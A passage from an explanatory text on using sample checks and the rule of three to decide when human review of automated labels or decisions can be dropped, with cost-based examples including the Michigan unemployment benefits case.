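n = 3h/c

If preventing one error is worth doing ten reviews, about 30 clean checks are enough. If it is worth doing 1,000 reviews, the curator needs about 3,000 clean checks. These counts are deliberately cautious because they use the upper bound on the error rate. With no prior knowledge, the expected error rate after 300 clean checks is about 0.3%, a third of the bound. A team might use this lower figure when errors do little harm and are easy to reverse.

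If a review takes one minute and a repair takes ten, review should stop once the error rate is below 10%. For the reaction labels from existing rules, the observed rate of 4.3% is well below this threshold, but the upper bound of 13% is above it. Two errors in 61 reactions, instead of 47, would have brought the bound below 10%, so the chemists could have settled whether to stop by planning a slightly larger sample.

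In the rare-class example, the same costs lead to opposite decisions for the two answers:

| | "Yes" answers | "No" answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time to review all | 99 hours | 16,568 hours |
| Repair time that review would save | 833 hours | 8 hours |
| Decision | Keep the review | Remove the review |

The "no" answers could run unattended even if each missed member caused 1,000 minutes of harm, since the total harm would be 833 hours. But to establish this, the curator would need to check about 3,000 "no" answers and find no missed members. A sample of that size has a 14% chance of including a missed member, in which case it would fail to show that the answers can run unattended, even though they can.

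The harm has to include the losses that errors cause other people. Michigan's agency demanded $35,475 in benefits and penalties from Patti Jo Cahoo. If a wrongful demand of that size is the harm and an examiner's review costs $30, the error rate would have to be below 0.085% to justify removing the examiner. Proving that the rate is that low would take about 3,500 checks with no errors, which is less than a tenth of the number of automated findings the agency later had to review.
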